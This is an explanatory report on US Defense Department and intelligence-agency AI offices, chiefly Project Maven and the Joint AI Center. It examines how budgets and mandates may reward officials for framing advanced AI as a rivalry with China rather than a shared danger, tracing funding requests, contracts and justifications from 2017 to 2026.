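# Pentagon and intelligence-agency AI programs and the framing of AI as a contest with China

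## What the offices are, how they get money, and the claim about them

Since 2017, the United States Department of Defense and the US intelligence agencies have set up a series of offices and programs for artificial intelligence (AI). Some develop software, some buy it from companies, and some set rules for how the armed services use it. Officials have justified most of them at least partly by pointing to China, which has its own military AI programs. One claim about these bodies is that their mandates and budgets gave the people in them a stake in describing the most advanced AI as a contest between states rather than a danger that states share. Because the claim is largely about budgets, understanding it requires some knowledge of how a Pentagon office is funded.

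### The main bodies

- Project Maven (2017) began as a Pentagon team that trained image-recognition software to pick out objects in drone video.
- The Joint AI Center (2018) was the Pentagon's first department-wide AI office, with the job of spreading AI through the armed services.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2022), absorbed the Joint AI Center and several data offices; the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, as Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported.
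- Replicator (2023) was a drive to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years.
- The intelligence agencies, among them the CIA and the National Security Agency, have run AI programs of their own throughout the period, and Congress sets out their funding in a classified annex.

### From request to appropriation

To get funded, an office needs three decisions. The President has to ask Congress for the money (the budget request). The armed services and intelligence committees have to permit the activity (authorization). Then Congress has to provide the funds (appropriation), working from bills that its appropriations committees write.

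The Pentagon typically starts planning its budget more than two years before the year in which it spends the money. The *Defense Primer* (2024) on planning and budgeting, from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes this process, which Robert McNamara introduced as Secretary of Defense in 1961. Policy officials first write planning guidance that aligns with the administration's strategy documents and its views on potential threats. Each military department or agency then drafts a five-year spending plan that describes the risks of underfunding particular programs. The first year of that plan becomes a budget estimate. The comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, reviews the estimate and normally sends the result to the White House budget office in December, for a presidential request in February.

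The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, complained in 2019 that the two-year lead time made it harder to bring in digital technology. Defenders of the system answer that officials can amend a request after sending it, or shift money between accounts later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*. Even so, AI changes so quickly that the reasons officials write down for a program will often be older than the software they end up buying.

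Congress authorizes programs mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy but provides no funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Money comes only from an appropriation, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations describes how Congress passes one. The House and Senate defense appropriations subcommittees, which also fund intelligence activities, hold hearings with civilian and military leaders and draft their bills. The House Appropriations Committee usually starts reporting bills in May or June, and the Senate committee in June. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and ending debate in the Senate can take 60 votes. If Congress misses the October 1 start of the fiscal year, it can pass a continuing resolution, which typically lets agencies keep spending at about the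 previous year's rate.

Congress often misses the deadline. In fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), the Pentagon went 42 days without new appropriations, ran on a stopgap until January 30, and then lost its funding again for a few days. Full-year funding came on February 3, four months late, and totaled $839.2 billion, $8.4 billion more than the department had requested. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House cleared a stopgap for fiscal 2027 on September 1, a month before the deadline, to run through December 11.

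The fiscal 2026 stopgap barred the Pentagon from starting new research and development programs but let existing ones continue. This is one reason officials value "program of record" status, which means a program has its own continuing place in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. Such a program is harder to end than an experiment, and its managers argue each year over how much money it should get but rarely have to defend its existence. Pentagon leaders have ordered this status for the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven.

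### The written reasons

Officials must justify their requests for money in writing. A 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's financial regulation lists the forms for research money, including one titled "RDT&E Budget Item Justification" (RDT&E means research, development, test and evaluation). The department also publishes overviews of its larger requests, which give a fair idea of which arguments its officials expect to work.

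Sometimes they name a rival outright. In the Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*, officials told Congress that the money would help to "combat China's unprecedented military buildup". A year later they were vaguer. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $500 million for a set of AI projects that are to help the department "stay ahead of our adversaries", and does not say in that passage who the adversaries are. (Department of War has been the Defense Department's secondary title since September 2025.)

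Officials don't have to cite a rival to justify a request for money, though. In the same overview, they asked for $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other buildings, saying that many are in poor or failing condition. They begin their case for $46 billion of AI computing with "enduring strategic advantage" but soon turn to waste. The department has been buying processors piecemeal, and they think a shared system would cost less and work better. An official can therefore win money by showing a need instead of a threat, but cannot easily ask for it without either.

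### Annual money and one-time money

Most of the Pentagon's money is discretionary, meaning Congress approves it each year through the process described above. Since 2025 the administration has also sought very large sums through budget reconciliation. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change the laws on mandatory spending, revenue or the debt limit. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* explains that Senate rules limit debate on the resulting bill, so it can pass with a simple majority. A party with a narrow majority can therefore fund its priorities without the other party's votes. The reconciliation law of July 2025 provided $156.2 billion for defense, and the Pentagon has until the end of fiscal 2029 to commit its share.

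The administration asked for $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion in mandatory money for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) reports that Jules Hurst, then performing the duties of comptroller, gave three reasons for putting an item in the mandatory request. The department has more freedom over when it commits mandatory funds, some items were one-time increases, and some technology, such as missile defense and autonomous weapons, is changing quickly. The mandatory request also includes the $46 billion for AI computing.

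Many of the legislators who control the annual budget dislike the arrangement. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, urged the department to bring these programs into the discretionary budget "where they belong". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects on practical grounds that a continuing resolution does not extend reconciliation money, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 law's funds almost a year after it passed. The committee's own 2027 bill moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into annual funds, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*.

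The rest of the request has fared badly. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the reconciliation law of June 2026 contained no money for defense, and that the House budget resolution of July allowed for $60 billion, not the $350 billion the administration wanted.

Annual money pays for staff and contracts that come up for renewal every year, so the people involved have a stake in keeping the case for them persuasive. One-time money can build an office or a data center much faster, but whoever depends on it will have to win the whole argument again or find a place in the annual budget before it runs out.

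### One imaginary office

A hypothetical Spare Parts AI Office has thirty people and wants $80 million a year for software that predicts which aircraft parts will run short. To have money in October 2028, it must start in 2026, while policy officials are writing the planning guidance. If those officials decide that a war with China over Taiwan is the main case to prepare for, the office's director can truthfully say that the software will cut warehouse costs, but can also say that it will keep fighters flying in the third week of a Pacific war. The second description may be just as true, and it matches the guidance that everyone who later reads the proposal will have.

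In 2027 the director's parent agency drafts its five-year plan. The plan cannot fund everything, and the agency has to describe the risk of leaving a program unfunded, so the director supplies a paragraph about grounded aircraft. Pentagon analysts review it. In the autumn the comptroller's staff ask whether thirty people can spend $80 million in a year, and in December the request goes to the White House. Congress receives it in February 2028, along with the justification form. That spring the director's superiors testify before appropriators who already think in terms of foreign threats. The Senate Appropriations Committee opened its case for the 2027 bill by naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If Congress misses the October deadline and passes a stopgap like the one for fiscal 2026, the office cannot start its program until the full-year bill passes, because the program is new.

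No one in this story has lied, but the director has learned which sentence gets funding and will use it again next year, when the office has sixty employees instead of thirty. No one had to ask whether the United States and China had a problem in common.

The budget process does not rule out that question. Starting in 1991, Congress paid the Pentagon to help secure and dismantle the former Soviet Union's weapons, under a program named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, on the grounds that stray warheads endangered everyone. If the guidance in the example had put accidents or savings first, the director would have written about those. Directors are under pressure to write about whatever the administration's strategy documents already rank highest, and for most of the period since 2017 that has included China.

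### Four terms

The rivalry framing means describing advanced AI mainly as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one side must win. An example is President Trump's September 2026 order on replacing the term "AI" with "super intelligence". According to Vincent, the President and his staff presented the new name as a way to commit the government to speeding up the technology to compete with advancing adversaries.

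In the shared-threat framing, advanced AI is mainly a danger that all states face and therefore have reason to limit together. In November 2023, the United States, China and other governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that tends toward this framing. They warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models and resolved to cooperate on the risks.

Officials can use both framings in one document, and it is often useful to ask which one they use to justify spending. They can also treat China as a military threat without using the rivalry framing. For example, the line about China's buildup in the fiscal 2026 overview concerns China's forces and does not mention AI. It is part of a general case for defense spending that also includes border security and missile defense.

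A constituency is a group inside or around government that has reason to defend a policy because the group's budget, authority or staff depends on it. It can include contractors and legislators as well as officials.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a few companies build. It does not include narrow military tools such as the image recognition in the early Project Maven. Several of the offices are older than the models now in dispute, so an official who called AI a race with China in 2018 may have been thinking of software that finds trucks in video.

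### The claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that officials write an office's mandate around a rival, saying the office exists because China is moving fast in military AI. Congress then funds that mandate, so the office's posts, contracts and budget lines depend on the rivalry. Later a new kind of AI appears that the founders did not have in mind. If national leaders see it as part of the contest, it falls within the office's existing mandate and is a reason to expand that mandate. If they see it as a danger common to all states, the natural responses are limits, inspections and talks with the rival, and much of that work would go to diplomats and regulators on other budgets. The office's officials therefore benefit from the first view, and they are also among the people leaders consult about which view is right.

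No one has to conspire for this to happen. The proposals that fit the guidance survive, and the people who wrote them rise.

The chain can also break. A mandate, for example, does not always bring money. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, notes that the White House issued two ambitious AI directives in June 2026 and then, the same month, sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request with no dedicated funds for the software they called for. Military commands mostly buy such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, so it competes with both. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells this kind of planning software, as the article discloses, so Lackey is part of the constituency. A shared danger might also enlarge a security office instead of shrinking it, if leaders gave that office the job of testing dangerous models or guarding them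 from theft.

Having a stake also doesn't show that anyone is insincere. A fire chief who wants a new engine has a stake in how the town thinks about fire, and may still be right about the danger. The officials who built these offices may have believed what they wrote about China, and China's military may be as serious a competitor as they said. The claim is about which views the budget rewards, and it could be true even if the officials were honest and correct.

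If the claim is right, four things should show up in the history of the offices.

1. The founding papers name a rival. This is the easiest prediction to meet and the least informative, because American defense officials name rivals when they ask for almost anything. A founding paper that named none would count against the claim more than a paper that named China would count for it.

2. Funding rises with the framing. The money should grow when officials stress the contest and lag when they do not. Any rise has to be set against the whole budget: the department's total request went from about $962 billion for fiscal 2026 to $1,450 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase of about half, so an AI program could have grown a great deal in that year without any special argument behind it.

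3. The office applies the framing to frontier AI, and not only to drones or image recognition. Here the claim takes a real risk. An office whose officials spoke of China only when discussing drones would have a stake in a contest over drones, and would tell us little about how the government came to see the most capable general-purpose models.

4. The office gives less weight to shared dangers. Its officials should say less than comparable bodies without such a mandate about accidents, loss of control or misuse that would hurt every country, and should be cooler toward joint limits. Silence is hard to read, however. A team that sorts drone video may never mention these dangers because nobody asked it to. The same silence means more in an office that buys frontier models and advises the Secretary of Defense on their use.

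## Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, started Project Maven on April 26, 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work told a new team to automate part of the work of watching drone video for the campaign against the armed group Islamic State (ISIS). This job had little to do with China or Russia, although Work wrote in the memo's first sentence that the department had to make better use of AI "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Pentagon officials of the time usually meant those two countries by "competitors".

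The phrase about competitors did reflect a real concern, though. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, had come from Work's "Third Offset" group, which looked for technologies that would keep the American military ahead of China and Russia. While in that group, Cukor persuaded Work to concentrate on AI, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024).

This makes the memo hard to use as a test of the claim's first prediction, that founding papers name a rival. In it, Work named no country, and the only enemy he named was ISIS, but the idea reached him through a group whose main concern was other great powers.

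### Sorting drone video

The military was recording far more video than anyone could watch. Work later cited Gorgon Stare, a surveillance system that kept 21 analysts busy full time on only 15 percent of its footage, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018).

Maven's engineers used image recognition. People labeled objects in images by hand, and the engineers trained a neural network on those images until it could pick out similar objects in new footage. The software flagged what it found, and an analyst decided whether it mattered. Cukor told a conference in July 2017 that the team was starting with 38 classes of objects, chiefly those relevant to the fight against ISIS. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and he said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", according to the Department of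 Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

At the same conference Cukor said "We are in an AI arms race", but he was talking about the big internet companies, not China.

The team began with six people, none of them an AI specialist. Outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem that came with plenty of data and where an occasional mistake would not be disastrous. Allen (2017), whose account of this early history appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the project's cost at about $70 million, without specifying whether that was one year's budget or the total so far. By early December 2017, about six months after the funding arrived, analysts were using the first algorithms on real drone missions. Allen also argued, as Cukor had not, that Russia and China were racing to adapt AI for espionage and war, and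 that this more or less obliged American agencies to do the same.

Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* puts the project's funding for fiscal 2020 at $221 million, about three times Allen's figure. The Pentagon's January 2018 strategy had already put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism, so the timing fits the claim. It would fit equally well if the project had worked and more units wanted it.

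### Google leaves, and China comes up

Google was one of the companies building the software. When Gizmodo reported this in March 2018, a Google spokesperson said the technology was "for non-offensive uses only", and the company described its contract as a test on unclassified images, according to Fortune (2018). More than 3,100 employees nonetheless signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war", The New York Times reported. The number later passed 4,000, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*. Nearly a dozen employees resigned. Google's leaders then announced that they would let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons, C4ISRNet reported.

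Maven's defenders answered first that it would save lives. Justin Poole, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, spoke of reducing the risk to troops. Captain Sean Heritage, who ran a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, said Maven was about "minimizing collateral damage". Work, who had left the Pentagon in July 2017, admitted that the military might fire a shot because of the software but said it might also save 500 Americans or 500 civilians. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, objected that counting lives saved hides the later effects of a technology, and that helping the American defense industry might also help other countries.

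At a conference on June 26, 2018, Work also pointed out that Google had opened an AI center in China. He expected the Chinese military to use whatever came out of the center, because under the government's policy of "civil-military fusion" companies share their technology with the armed forces, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). Heritage repeated the point. Work was by then on the advisory board of Govini, a data company, and he later became vice chair of a national commission on AI.

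Work was accusing Google's employees of inconsistency. If the center did help China's military, Google had a reason to close it, but that had no bearing on whether software for spotting vehicles in Iraq was worth building. Others came closer to framing AI as a rivalry. General Mike Holmes, who led Air Combat Command, praised Maven and described his job as competing with "world-class peer competitors". Josh Marcuse, executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, wanted to defend democracy from adversaries that would use AI, though he also called the technology "really, really dangerous" and wanted the companies' help in using it safely.

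The order of events supports part of the claim. Starting the project in April 2017 had required only a single vague phrase about competitors. Its supporters began to name China fourteen months later, when they needed cooperation from people outside the department who were free to refuse. However, they were trying to persuade engineers, who had no vote on budgets.

Google has since returned to Pentagon work and is one of several companies that have agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In April 2026, about 600 Google employees signed another letter to Pichai, this one opposing classified work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026).

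### From video to targeting

Palantir, which sells software for combining data, became Maven's main partner after Google left. Its Maven Smart System puts information from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on one map. By 2024, the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models mark a possible target with a yellow box. A user who selects the target can compare nearby aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and check its effects on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do this with eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

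Much of the system took shape at an Army headquarters, the 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers there tried it in a series of exercises, some with live fire, and developers from at least 21 companies revised it in 90-day cycles. Commanders judged it more by how efficiently the unit found and struck targets than by whether the developers had kept to a plan. Soldiers at first doubted that it worked, and later switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a famous targeting team from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The comparison favors the software because it sets an exercise against a real war, and Probasco relied heavily on interviews with the people who had built and used it. Even so, it would be hard to attribute the whole gap to these limitations.

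The move from intelligence to artillery gave the 18th Airborne's gunners some of the money that intelligence officials had planned to spend on other things. This was a budget fight that involved no foreign rival.

The Pentagon's inspector general looked at the team's contracts in 2022 and found that the team had managed them successfully but had not written down how. The lack of documentation raised the risk of lapses as staff changed and the program grew, Defense One (2022) reported.

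In the same year, the Biden administration divided Maven between two bodies. The geospatial agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, took the image-recognition models. CDAO took the text functions and paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses. The transfer was delayed, and in October 2022 an official blamed Congress, according to Demarest's *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022). The geospatial agency's share became a program of record in 2023, according to a Palantir press release cited in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). That change is separate from the better-known 2026 order, which concerns the Maven Smart System.

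### Contracts and users

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. It was to bring the system to thousands of users in five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or for a function such as transport. A year later officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, saying that they expected more demand. (A ceiling is the most that the government may order under a contract, which can be much more than it spends.)

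The fullest explanation from 2024 came from the seller, Palantir. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) quotes company executives, who talked about commanders struggling to see where their own forces were because the location data came from many sources. They also talked about congested supply lines and the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). The nearest they came to mentioning China was a remark that some users would be "in some of the remote island chains across the world".

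In 2024 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, pressed the House Armed Services Committee for more money, saying that tens of thousands of people were already using Maven, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Sankar could cite the program's popularity instead of a threat.

Every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

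### The war with Iran

The United States went to war with Iran in late February 2026. CSIS reports that in the first 24 hours American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before the system existed. After 38 days the total was 13,000, according to Stanley. These figures measure speed and don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defense official complained that viewers of a Pentagon demonstration video had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

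Maven was spreading at least as fast in percentage terms before the war in Iran, although officials credit the war with its growth. CSIS puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that the system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 since the war began. The number therefore grew about two and a half times in the eight months before January and doubled in the eight months after, though more people joined in the second period.

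On March 9, about ten days into the fighting, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. He moved oversight from the geospatial agency to CDAO and put all the contracts under an existing Army agreement with Palantir. He wrote that the new status would bring the stable funding commanders needed "to fight and win wars", and that the system would help them "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries in all domains". Feinberg does not name China or Iran in the passages reporters have published.

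The war probably did not prompt the order. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that she had expected the order because contracts had grown and use had widened the previous year. She also urged people to look at technology executives' ties to the Trump administration, and pointed to Palantir chairman Peter Thiel's closeness to the Vice President.

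Probasco, who works at a Georgetown University research center, had a simpler explanation for the growth: "people like it". Probasco thought Maven might never have grown so fast if it had been a program of record, and did not strictly need to become one. The status mainly served to make the armed services start organizing training and maintenance. Probasco also thought that Palantir had wanted the status, and imagined that it was good for the company's business.

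The transition was still in progress in August, when a Pentagon official said only that the department was continuing to evaluate its options (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). Use of Maven still kept spreading. The Marine Corps is widening access under licenses that took effect on October 1 (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). NATO's version became fully operational in June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*), and Poland signed a contract for the software in November (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

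Feinberg also helped Palantir outside Maven. On August 4 he signed a one-page memo, titled "Funding Palantir," telling officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027. His reason was that Palantir was helping the department understand delays in the production and maintenance of munitions. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reported that officials would not specify what they were buying, and that one called such memos standard practice. Because Palantir has so many products in the department, it has many reasons to want large defense budgets, and few of them depend on how anyone describes AI.

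### Two versions of the 2027 request

Reports give very different figures for Maven's next budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* reports that the Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027 alone to widen access to the Maven Smart System. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* reports a request for $2.3 billion over five years for Maven and a "joint fires network" that would send battlefield intelligence directly to weapons.

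The five-year version cannot be right if DefenseScoop's yearly figures are. The $1.5 billion belongs to a budget line for command software, Mission Command Applications, which has grown as follows:

| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million (planned spending) |
| 2026 | More than $240 million (planned spending) |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion (request) |
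| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion each year (planned requests) |

That adds up to at least $9.6 billion from 2027 to 2031. CSIS also gives $2.3 billion for Maven and the fires network together, but as the request for fiscal 2027 alone. This fits much better, because the whole command software line would account for about $2 billion and the fires network could account for most of the rest. ISS Tracker compares the $2.3 billion with the previous year's "nearly $1.3 billion through 2029." That was the contract ceiling, and confusing it with annual funding may be how a one-year request came to be described as a five-year one.

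Maven's budget line would grow more than eightfold in one year, while the Pentagon's total request grew by about half, so a general rise in defense spending cannot explain the increase. Officials attributed it to Maven's change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record. They also wrote about replacing scattered deployments with one system for all the armed services. The increase remains a request until Congress passes a full-year bill.

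### Rivalry or use?

Stanley gave the fullest official case for Maven in testimony submitted to a House subcommittee in May 2026. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) traces Maven from analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video to the strikes on Iran. Comparing it with the earlier justifications shows how the reasons given for Maven have changed.

| Year | Who gave the reasons | Main reasons | Opponent named |
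|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Work, in the founding memo | An advantage over "competitors"; too much video to watch | ISIS |
| 2018 | Work and others, after the Google protest | Saving lives; Google's work in China | China |
| 2024 | Palantir executives, on the new contract | One map from many sources of data | None |
| 2026 | Feinberg and Stanley | Stable funding; faster targeting | Iran (Stanley) |

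China appears as an argument for Maven in 2018, when the project was losing a supplier, but not afterward. The largest funding increase came when officials were talking about software licenses and a war in the Middle East. On this evidence, Maven grew mostly because soldiers and commanders used it, first against ISIS, then in exercises, and then against Iran. The claim's second prediction, that funding rises with the framing of AI as a contest with China, fits Maven's history poorly.

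There are reasons not to dismiss it altogether. Without Work's worry about competitors, Maven might not have had such a powerful sponsor in 2017. CJADC2 also makes most sense for a very large war against a well-armed state, and officials who justify Maven as part of that network may make readers think of China without naming it. The people who cite Maven's success in Iran are also asking for money. At the conference where Mazol gave the new user count, the deputy undersecretary called funding for secure government data centers a top legislative priority.

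Many people now have an interest in keeping Maven, including its program office, its contractor, its more than 100,000 users, and commanders who would complain if it disappeared. They can defend it by pointing to whatever war is going on at the time. They benefit from the belief that the United States will keep fighting and that speed wins, which doesn't depend on rivalry with China and would survive a thaw between the two countries.

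### How much Maven depends on frontier AI

Maven began using frontier AI after November 2024, when Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced they would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. Language models let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS cites an unnamed official at the geospatial agency, who told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. A single anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, Maven's managers would not want to give up these models.

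In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to another, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Palantir says its software can run on a variety of models.

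So Maven's managers have an interest in having at least one good language model available, with few conditions on its use. That would put them at odds with a developer that imposes limits, and perhaps with a government that does. It gives them much less reason to care whether frontier AI as a whole is a race or a shared danger. If the United States and China agreed to stop building more powerful models, Maven's maps, data feeds, image recognition and installed language models would all keep working. The department also has a separate main platform for frontier models, GenAI.mil, which by Stanley's count had over 1.2 million users in May.

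Nor did Maven's officials have much to say about dangers that all countries share, which is unsurprising in people who were explaining targeting software.

Stanley mentioned China only briefly in his testimony, while arguing for new government data centers where the department could train its own large models on classified data. He told the subcommittee that experts estimated the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing power behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. He did not use the comparison to argue for Maven.

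## The Joint AI Center and the National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2022

Maven was one team with one task, while the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was meant to spread AI through the whole Defense Department. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed the memo creating the center on June 27, 2018, as Google was withdrawing from Maven. That August, Congress used the annual defense authorization act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary panel to advise Congress on how to organize and pay for AI. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. In 2022, the Pentagon merged the center into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

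The center and the commission are a better test than Maven of whether the rivalry framing moved money and authority in these years. Maven's managers could point to a war, but the center's managers had to ask for money before they had built anything, and the commissioners had only arguments, many of them about China.

### An idea older than China's plan

The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, recommended a central, well-funded AI organization in October 2016, according to GovAI's *Pentagon Debuts Artificial Intelligence Hub*. Nine months later, in July 2017, China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). The plan probably made it easier to win support for the board's idea, but it came too late to have inspired it.

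The department also had a management problem. It had about 600 AI projects in 2018, Futurism reported, and much of its data was in incompatible formats. That April, Mike Griffin, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told senators that the department had plenty of innovators but was short of time and of skill in adapting commercial technology. The Washington Times (2018) presented the planned center as part of an effort to compete with China.

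Patrick Shanahan put the center under Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer. The military services had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI project worth more than $15 million a year, and the center would provide shared data, tools and standards. In the first paragraph of his memo, Shanahan also asked for a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety", probably with the Google protest in mind, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018).

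Shanahan wanted to "expand Joint Force advantages", according to MeriTalk, and named no foreign country in the passages that reporters quoted. The references to China came from people outside the Pentagon. Robert Work, the founder of Maven, called the center a first step in responding to plans by China, and to a lesser extent Russia, to dominate the technology. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, compared China's approach to AI with the American moon program.

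### One paragraph about China

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy made the Joint AI Center its "focal point". The strategy is classified, but the Department of Defense published a 17-page summary in February 2019. It names China and Russia in one paragraph of its introduction. Officials wrote that the two countries' military investments in AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages" and to destabilize the international order, so the United States had to adopt AI too. The conclusion returns to the point but refers only to "adversaries and competitors". Most of the pages in between are about maintenance, training, paperwork and partnerships with companies.

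Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) reported that the Pentagon had cast Chinese weapons development as an existential threat to the international order, which is rather stronger than what the officials wrote. Axios also noted that President Trump's executive order on AI, signed the day before, did not name China, so the Pentagon evidently chose to do so itself.

Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, repeated the paragraph almost word for word to a House subcommittee in December 2018. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the center's first director and no relation to Patrick Shanahan, repeated it to a Senate subcommittee three months later. *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019) added only that the two countries were "strategic competitors".

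This closely resembles the behavior of the imaginary director who learns which sentence gets funding. It shows that by the end of 2018 the Pentagon had a standard justification for AI, which officials used when they spoke to the committees that authorize their programs. It doesn't tell us much about what either man believed, since people repeat approved language whether they agree with it or not.

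### Helicopters, hurricanes and hackers

The center's first four projects had much less to do with China. One was Maven's work on drone video. In another, staff tried to predict which parts of the Army's H-60 helicopters would fail. Deasy explained that the software had enough training data, the savings would be measurable, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis wanted more aircraft ready to fly. A third team reused Maven's tools to help with wildfires and hurricanes, and a fourth looked for intruders on the Pentagon's networks.

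Only the last of the three new projects was clearly aimed at foreign opponents. Shanahan promised another for fiscal 2020 that would be "much more oriented" toward operations against "peer and near-peer competitors". In the meantime he wanted quick, visible successes, such as keeping a helicopter in service. The office seems to have chosen some of its work for reasons other than the rivalry it used to justify its existence.

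Shanahan described the center as a startup inside the department. Its own employees worked with specialists on rotation from elsewhere in the Pentagon. The center was short of data scientists, engineers and product managers, and in September 2019 Shanahan announced he would also hire an ethicist, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Seeks Ethicist to Guide Deployment of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

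The center had less power than its name suggests. Deasy and Shanahan both told Congress that it coordinated the larger projects but did not control their execution or funding. They expected it to have a greater role "when properly resourced", implying that it needed more resources.

### The center's budget

| Fiscal year | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Request in June to shift money from other accounts | $70 million |
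| 2020 | Budget | $242 million |
| 2021 | Request | $290 million |

For fiscal 2019, officials had to seek an amendment or supplement to spending bills already moving through Congress. The 2018 figure comes from ExecutiveGov, and the later ones come from NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), which cites the Pentagon comptroller's budget overview.

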